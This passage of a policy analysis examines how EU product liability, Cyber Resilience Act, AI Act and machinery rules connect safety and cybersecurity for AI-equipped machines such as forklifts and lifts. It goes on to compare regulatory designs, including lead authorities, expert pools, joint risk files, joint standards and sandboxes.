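The worker may also want compensation from the manufacturer. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older trucks remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that the manufacturer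 was careless.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including product safety requirements and "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". For a forklift, a requirement to check the signatures on updates is relevant to safety, while a requirement to encrypt the shift roster probably is not. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a person detector sold separately, courts must also take into account its failure to do so.

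According to Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026), in *EU Trends and Developments*, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act or the Machinery Regulation can inform a court's finding that a product was defective. Under the Product Liability Directive, the court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption.

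The Machinery Regulation's section on corruption clearly meets this condition, because its purpose is to prevent hazardous situations. It is less certain that the Cyber Resilience Act does, because of the recital that leaves the safety risks of a security breach to other product laws. The worker's lawyer would do better to rely on the machinery rules, at least if they apply to the truck.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from a lack of updates needed to maintain safety and those updates were within the manufacturer's control. If someone publishes a pattern that hides people from the camera and the manufacturer never releases a fix, the manufacturer may be liable for an accident years after the sale. If the manufacturer offers a fix but the warehouse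 refuses to install it, the manufacturer can argue that the missing update was outside its control.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply updates during a support period, normally at least five years, or longer if the product can be expected to stay in use for longer. The directive itself does not require updates. Claims under the directive generally expire 10 years after the manufacturer places the truck on the market. A substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product, so the differing definitions of the term can also affect compensation.

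The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the worker because an attacker contributed to the injury. If a defective signature check and a forged update together caused the accident, the manufacturer must pay in full and can then try to recover the money from the attacker. But a successful attack does not prove that the truck was defective, because nobody is entitled to expect protection against every attacker. If criminals spent months defeating a well-designed signature system, a court might find that the truck was safe enough. The manufacturer may also have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though member states can restrict this defence.

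### Could liability alone connect safety and security?

The argument for relying on liability is that the manufacturer owes the same compensation whether an accident or an attack injured the worker, provided a defect contributed. A manufacturer that expects to pay in both cases has a reason to have its safety and security engineers work together, without any law telling it how to organise them. It may also be liable both for failing to release a necessary fix and for releasing one that makes the truck miss kneeling workers. It therefore has to weigh the two risks against each other, which neither a rule requiring quick patching nor one requiring thorough testing would make it do. The manufacturer also knows its product better than legislators do.

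Liability law also helps the injured person find out what caused the harm. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the update logs that no accident report contained. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

These incentives weaken when damages could exceed what the company can pay, which is a particular risk when every truck has the same flaw. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an attack on the whole fleet injures 500 people, at a cost of €200,000 each. The attack would cost €100 million, so the expected cost is €1 million a year. A second detector that prevented these injuries would be worth buying at €600,000 a year. But a manufacturer with only €20 million can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is €200,000 a year, and the detector would cost it three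 times as much as it saves. Insurance could correct this if the premium covered the full expected cost, but the directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance.

The claimant also has to notice that they have a claim. The directive eases proof when a case is technically complex, and an injured worker does not have to show whether an attack or an error made the truck fail to detect her. But a near miss gives rise to no claim, and the directive does not compensate a business for lost production or for damage to property used only for work. An attacker who uses a safe stop to shut down a warehouse for a week could therefore cause large financial losses without giving anyone a claim under these rules.

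Courts also need a standard for how secure a forklift should be. The directive takes much of that standard from product safety law. If the regulations were removed and only liability remained, judges would have to work out the standard case by case, after people had been hurt. They would have no earlier cases to learn from, because no injury from an attack on an AI component has been documented so far.

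Liability is therefore useful alongside advance checks but cannot adequately replace them. It is most likely to work when the manufacturer is well funded or insured and defects in its products injure people one at a time. It works least well against a rare attack that reaches thousands of machines at once through a shared update channel, which somebody has to examine before the first accident.

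## Which legal and institutional designs could connect the two

The gaps between these laws raise the question of how regulators should be organised. In 2016 the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned a study of what should happen to safety regulation once nearly every product contains a computer and a network connection. The study, *Standardisation and Certification of Safety, Security and Privacy* (Leverett, Clayton and Anderson, 2017), considered three main answers: one powerful cybersecurity regulator for every sector, security experts inside each sector's regulator, or a mixture of the two.

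### The 2017 study and what came of it

One proposal was for a few general laws covering liability, software updates and the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Each sector would keep its own regulators and detailed rules, because the safety of a car or an infusion pump also depends on who uses it and where. A new European Safety and Security Engineering Agency would supply the expertise that the regulators lacked.

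Leverett and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from the history of road transport, health care and energy. American car regulators first believed that crash tests would be enough, but later found that they also had to force recalls. In the 1980s, software defects in the Therac, a radiation machine, injured or killed several patients. The victims had to rely on liability law. Leverett and colleagues note that five years passed between the first incidents and public safety reports.

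The US electricity regulator required security controls at critical power plants, including any plant that could restart while the grid was down. It did not let operators pass the cost on to customers. An operator could therefore save money by giving up a plant's ability to restart without the grid, which would make a blackout harder to end.

These cases are good evidence for rules that still apply after a product is sold and for regulators who know their sector. They are weaker evidence for a new agency, because none of them shows such an agency operating.

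Several of the study's seven recommendations have since become law, at least in part.

| Recommendation in 2017 | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Create a safety and security engineering agency, or give an existing agency that role | Not adopted; ENISA works on cybersecurity and has no general role in product safety |
| Update product liability for systems that combine products and services | Adopted in the 2024 directive, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
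| Have manufacturers certify that products are secure by default and can receive updates online | Largely adopted in the Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 and with exemptions |
| Report breaches and vulnerabilities to affected users and relevant regulators | Partly adopted; safety regulators may not receive the reports |
| Move standards bodies towards considering safety and security together | Begun, for example with EN 50742 for machinery |
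| Encourage secure development and documented handling of vulnerabilities, with pressure from safety regulators | Largely adopted in the Cyber Resilience Act, but a safety regulator does not always enforce it |
| Assess whole systems, including their use and maintenance, instead of single products | Mostly not adopted, although aviation's Part-IS covers organisations as well as aircraft |

The EU has adopted most of the general laws that Leverett and colleagues recommended, but it has not created the agency they proposed. They also wanted devices to receive online fixes for both safety and security flaws, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act requires updates only for security flaws.

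### General law or sector law

Care robots show why it is hard to choose between one general law and separate sector laws. They work closely with children, elderly people and people with disabilities, and may record their behaviour. A care robot can fall under machinery law, and under medical device law if it has a medical purpose. Before the Cyber Resilience Act, EU law covered a care robot's physical safety and cybersecurity in largely separate frameworks, and the certification schemes under the 2019 Cybersecurity Act were voluntary.

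One solution is to treat security as part of safety, so that nobody can call a robot safe without examining its security. This works well for an attack that moves the robot's arm, but less well for one that copies a patient's health data, which may do serious harm without injuring anyone. A separate security law would therefore still be needed alongside a safety law.

Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2022), in *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)*, preferred a general law that would cover as much as possible because, in their view, safety is turning into cybersecurity in most circumstances. They were writing a few months before the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act. Under their proposal, manufacturers would have to analyse hazards, prove their security in practice and keep servicing their products. Each member state would have a strong authority that could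 inspect companies and ban products, and ENISA would coordinate these authorities.

Their example is a surgical robot. An attacker on the hospital's network imitates the signals from the surgeon's console, and the robot makes a false movement that injures the patient. A law that covered only the robot would miss attacks through the network, so they wanted the act to cover whole systems. The final act exempts medical devices, so medical device law covers the robot, and mostly the NIS 2 Directive covers the hospital's network.

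Legislators did adopt a general law, but they let most manufacturers assess themselves, which Ludvigsen and Nagaraja opposed. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's starting claim is too broad for products with AI, because stricter cybersecurity would not help when a camera model fails to recognise a crouching worker.

### Who supervises now

Four kinds of public body share the work:

- National market surveillance authorities enforce product laws.
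- National cybersecurity authorities supervise organisations under NIS 2, and the CSIRTs receive reports of attacks.
- The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. It is also the only authority for many AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, but not for AI related to products covered by the laws in Annex I of the AI Act.
- ENISA runs the reporting platform for exploited vulnerabilities and supports national authorities, but it cannot order a manufacturer to recall a product.

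If a company built a forklift around its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the forklift. In the areas it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises and order companies to give it access to their systems. A national authority that suspects a violation in those areas can ask the office to act. According to the amended text published by the Future of Life Institute, the office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

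The roles fit together best for products such as the lift with an AI door camera. The authority that supervises lifts normally also enforces the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act for them, so a single office can deal with the doors, the model and the network link. For an ordinary forklift, one authority may be responsible for machinery and another for cybersecurity, and it is unclear which makes the final decision.

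The AI Act also requires national authorities to have expertise in cybersecurity. Bagni (2026) points out in *Regulatory Sandboxes as a Bridge Between AI and Cybersecurity* that this helps explain why Italy proposed its national cybersecurity agency as an AI authority.

### A shared pool of experts

The case for a central body is that security experts are scarce and the same weaknesses appear in many sectors. Leverett and colleagues found 26 transport regulators on a Commission web page and wondered whether each could hire even one security engineer. If each regulator needed one for 20 days a year, together they would need 520 days, which two or three full-time engineers could cover. Hiring one for each regulator would leave 26 engineers spending most of the year on other work.

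Demand would be uneven in practice. A flaw in a component used in cars, pumps and forklifts could bring requests from a dozen regulators in the same week. But because the requests would all concern the same flaw, much of the investigation would need to be done only once.

Leverett and colleagues illustrated what an agency could do by retelling a real attack as if the agency had existed. In 2013 and 2014, the Dragonfly campaign infected energy and manufacturing companies, probably a few hundred of them. The attackers began with deceptive emails and later tampered with the downloads of firms that make industrial control software, so customers who installed updates also installed malware. In the retelling, the agency notices the attacks early, warns the energy regulators and helps the software firms fix their downloads. This is plausible and helps explain the proposal, but it doesn't test it,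 because Leverett and colleagues chose the outcome.

A more serious objection is that central experts may not know how a forklift brakes or how nurses use a pump. The 2017 proposal partly answers this objection, because the agency would also employ safety and usability engineers and would only advise, leaving decisions to sector regulators. The agency's advice would also be independent of national security services, which may want to keep a vulnerability secret so they can use it.

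The EU could get much of the benefit of a new agency by adding a small group of safety engineers to ENISA, an alternative Leverett and colleagues would accept.

### Security specialists inside each regulator

A specialist who works daily with people who know the product can judge more easily whether a weakness could injure someone. Regulators also cannot rely on manufacturers for security expertise. According to Leverett and colleagues, many of the engineers whom manufacturers sent to official working groups in 2017 had none, and often did not know that they lacked it.

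However, a lone specialist may fall behind new methods of attack, and colleagues who have never worked with security may overrule them. Small regulators may not be able to pay enough to keep a good specialist.

Temporary postings from a central pool would help with these problems. Leverett and colleagues suggested placing security engineers at ACER, the EU agency through which energy regulators cooperate, because it already combines permanent staff with people on loan from national authorities. A security engineer could spend two years with a machinery authority and then return to ENISA knowing more about how machines injure people.

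### One lead authority for each product

If the cybersecurity authority tells the forklift's manufacturer to install a fix today and the machinery authority tells it to finish the braking tests first, the manufacturer cannot obey both. A lead authority could decide, for example, that the manufacturer must install the fix at once and that the forklifts must run at walking pace until the tests are complete.

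CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note on supervised tests of AI, describes a similar arrangement. One authority, which a contributor called a "single director of works", would be the company's contact. A network of other authorities would support it, each joining only the cases that concern it. The authorities would share documents through secure channels and meet regularly, perhaps monthly.

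A lead authority may see every problem in terms of its own field. A machinery authority, for example, may underestimate a cyberattack, and the cybersecurity authority may stop paying attention once another authority is in charge. The other authorities should therefore keep their emergency powers, and the lead authority should have to give written reasons when it rejects their advice. Even with these safeguards, a lead authority would be quicker than two authorities that wait for each other.

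### Requirements in each sector's law

Sector rules can describe the harm precisely. Part-IS addresses how a security risk could affect flight, and the Machinery Regulation addresses whether interference could create a hazardous situation. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, calls the Machinery Regulation a necessary update for robots and notes that it also covers autonomy and contact between robots and people. The approach also fits the AI Act, which ultimately treats cybersecurity as part of product safety law, according to *The Cybersecurity and AI Nexus in the EU Digital Acquis*.

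Legislators took this route when they moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements. They did so because the two laws might overlap, according to a recital cited in the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

But a supplier may sell the same person detector for forklifts, cars and hospital robots. The supplier would then have to follow three sets of rules, which legislators may update years apart. A worker beside a forklift could be less protected from the same flaw than a pedestrian in front of a car.

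A short common clause in every sector's law would reduce this problem. It could require manufacturers to trace security weaknesses to possible injuries, check whether safety responses give attackers new access, and record where cybersecurity and safety conflict. Each sector could then add its own tests and limits. Adopting the clause would still take years, because legislators would have to amend many laws.

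### One compulsory risk file

Manufacturers can often combine their risk assessments already, but they don't have to. A compulsory joint file would require every manufacturer to record accidental and malicious causes of harm in one place. For the forklift, one entry might read:

- Hazard: the truck moves towards a person and does not brake.
- Causes: an unfamiliar posture, a dirty lens, a forged update or a printed pattern.
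- Assumption: the camera and the scanner fail independently, which is true only if they do not share an update key.
- Safety response: if the camera fails, the truck stops and opens a remote connection, which must accept only authorised technicians.
- Conflict: retesting a security fix takes 30 days, during which the trucks remain vulnerable.
- Decision: the trucks run at walking pace until the test is complete. The head of engineering is responsible.

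The argument for such a file is that the manufacturer knows the product best and that contradictions are easier to find once the assumptions are in writing. Finding them also depends on someone reading the file critically, and no outsider has to do that before an ordinary forklift is sold.

The law could leave the detailed safety and cybersecurity analyses separate and require a joint file containing only their shared parts: the hazards, assumptions, safety responses, conflicts and decisions. The security details could be in an annex with restricted access. This could avoid most of the problems with a fuller file, which critics could reasonably expect to repeat the two existing reports. A file that includes every vulnerability would also go out of date within weeks, and a thief could use it to plan an attack on the truck.

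### Joint standards under Article 40(2)

Many engineers rely more on standards than on the text of a law, so a joint standard could change everyday practice without creating a new duty. The amended Article 40(2) of the AI Act requires the Commission to request joint standards, which could give a presumption of conformity with both the Act and a product law listed in Annex I.

The Cyber Resilience Act is not in Annex I, so the Commission's request does not have to cover it. A joint standard for lifts could therefore cover the door mechanism and the AI model together but leave update signatures to a different committee. The Commission should include the Act in its request anyway, since nothing in Article 40(2) appears to prevent it.

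Joint standards could also take even longer than the AI standards, which are already late. Leverett and colleagues describe how arguments among nineteen committees held up smart meters in Britain for years. In Spain, eight of the nine network operators formed a consortium and agreed on standards, and their meters cost only €40 each. The comparison does not prove that fewer committees were the cause, but it suggests giving the job to one small group. That group could leave the existing standards as they are and specify only what safety and security engineers must tell each other, and when.

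### Notified bodies qualified in both fields

An outside assessor may notice a hazard that the manufacturer's safety and security teams have each left to the other, but only if the assessor understands both fields. The July 2026 amendment lets an assessment body submit a single application to qualify under both the AI Act and a Section A product law, such as the one on lifts, if the product law provides for this.

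A single application does not guarantee that one person, or even one team, understands both the brakes and the model. The arrangement also leaves out machinery law and the Cyber Resilience Act, which are not in Section A.

Ludvigsen and Nagaraja consider security assessment too costly and dangerous to leave to private parties, and would give it to national authorities. Their concern is reasonable because a manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, which may be reluctant to fail a product and lose a customer. But the authorities would have to recruit many more engineers, which would delay products. It would be more practical for authorities to repeat a sample of the private assessments and publish how often their results differ.

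Leverett and colleagues wanted safety and security laboratories to jointly investigate incidents involving products already sold, so that each could learn from the other. Joint investigations would also help with products that no notified body has examined. An unexplained forklift accident would be a good first case, because the investigators would not know in advance whether it was a safety or a security problem.

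### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Every member state must have at least one sandbox for AI, alone or with other states, by 2 August 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act provides for cybersecurity sandboxes, but they are optional. It also lets manufacturers of high-risk AI products take part in the AI sandboxes.

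Bagni, who is also a legal officer at the Commission, proposes connecting AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act sandboxes in national networks. A lift manufacturer could then show the same officials how its door camera responds to poor light, a printed pattern and a forged update. At the end of an AI Act sandbox, the authority has to write a report that the manufacturer can use in its conformity assessment. The Cyber Resilience Act does not provide for such a report, and Bagni thinks this could make its sandboxes less attractive.

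Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem*, also want to combine AI and cybersecurity tests. They warn that some authorities may lack the staff and equipment, and that companies may choose the country with the most lenient sandbox. They would prefer countries to share sandboxes instead of running nearly 30 separate ones.

The CybeRights Center's policy note, from a workshop that Longo, Bagni and Seferi helped to organise, raises a more basic doubt about sandboxes. A sandbox usually has no hypothesis and no method to guarantee reproducible results, so it is not a scientific experiment, and a product that does well there may still fail elsewhere. Sandboxes also have few places, and most manufacturers will never use one.

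Sandboxes are more valuable if they also test the laws. The note describes a pilot that a country's telecommunications, data protection and innovation authorities ran together. The pilot's main benefit was revealing where their rules overlapped or conflicted. If a sandbox revealed such a conflict in the rules for lifts, the authorities could publish a solution for every manufacturer.

The AI Act's sandbox rules will apply to high-risk AI in machinery only once the Commission has written the Act's requirements into machinery law. Until then, a new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of these systems in real conditions, such as a working warehouse, under a plan agreed with the authority.

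### How the designs compare

Nobody seems to have tried these designs on the same products and compared the results, so the entries in this table are judgements. "Both directions" means that a design covers attacks that lead to injuries, and also covers faults and safety responses that weaken security.

| Design | Both directions? | Conflicts? | Expertise needed | Cost to manufacturers | Speed | Clear responsibility? |
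|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool of experts | Yes, with both kinds of engineer | Advises on them | High, in one place | Low | Medium at ENISA, slow for a new agency | No, it only advises |
| Specialists in sector regulators | Yes, if they work with safety staff | Can judge them | High, in many places | Low | Medium | Yes, within the sector |
| Lead authority | Only with outside advice | Decides them | Medium | Low | Fairly fast | Yes |
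| Sector law | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | High, for those who write it | Medium | Slow | Yes, within the sector |
| Compulsory risk file | Yes | Records them | High, at the manufacturer | Medium, more for small firms | Medium | Yes, if it names who decides |
| Joint standards | Yes, if the committee has both skills | Can provide a method | High, in the committee | Low once available | Slow | No change |
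| Notified bodies with both skills | Yes, for products they check | Can question decisions | High and scarce | High | Slow | The manufacturer stays responsible |
| Sandboxes | Yes, for participants | Good at revealing them | High, at the authority | Medium | From August 2027 | Only with a lead authority |

The most useful design is probably a combination of a short joint risk file, a lead authority and a shared pool of experts whom that authority can call. The risk file addresses more of the problem than any other single design, but it needs a competent reader and does not settle disputes between authorities. A lead authority can settle them but may need the experts to understand the file. This combination would cost less than sending every product to a notified body, and the EU would not have to wait for a complete set of joint standards.

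### The case for simplifying first

Some critics think the EU should reduce its rules before connecting them more closely. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the July 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly gained time.

A study for the European Parliament's industry committee, published on 30 October 2025, supports part of this criticism. It found redundant impact assessments, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, GDPR, DMA*. The law firm Ashurst's summary, *What’s up with AI and the EU Digital Framework?*, adds that overlaps between the AI Act and related laws discourage the use of AI and delay products. The burden falls especially on small companies. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* reports that the study recommends short-, medium- and long-term measures to reduce friction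 between the laws while protecting rights, trust and safety.

The argument for simplification is stronger than supporters of closer connection sometimes admit. A small forklift manufacturer may have only one engineer who understands both brakes and software. If that engineer spends a week describing the same test for another authority, no testing gets done that week. This loss of testing time is certain, whereas nobody has yet documented an injury from an attack on an AI component. Adding a new joint file to the existing assessments could therefore make the forklift less safe.

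According to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”*, a February 2026 study for the Parliament's internal market committee found that the Commission's simplification proposals tended to weaken data protection and AI supervision. The study appeared before legislators agreed the final text of the July amendment, so its criticism may not apply to every change they adopted.

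Simplifying EU law conflicts less with connecting its cybersecurity and safety rules than this debate suggests, because legislators can drop duplicate tests and still keep the only duty to check training data for poisoning. For each duty, they can ask which hazards would go unchecked without it. They should make a joint file compulsory only if it replaces the overlapping parts of existing files.

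### Reforms still under way

The current Cybersecurity Act defines ENISA's tasks, so the Commission's January 2026 proposal to replace it would be the natural place to give the agency safety engineers. Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December.

The Commission has also planned to revise the general framework for product law, which dates from 2008 and provides common definitions and assessment procedures for many sector laws. No revised framework appears to be in force yet. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would amend six product laws, including the Machinery Regulation. This reform is narrower, dealing with digitalisation and the Commission's substitute specifications, so it does not replace the wider revision.

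The wider revision could introduce the joint risk file for forklifts, lifts and many other products at once. Cars and aircraft have their own approval systems, so they would need separate changes.
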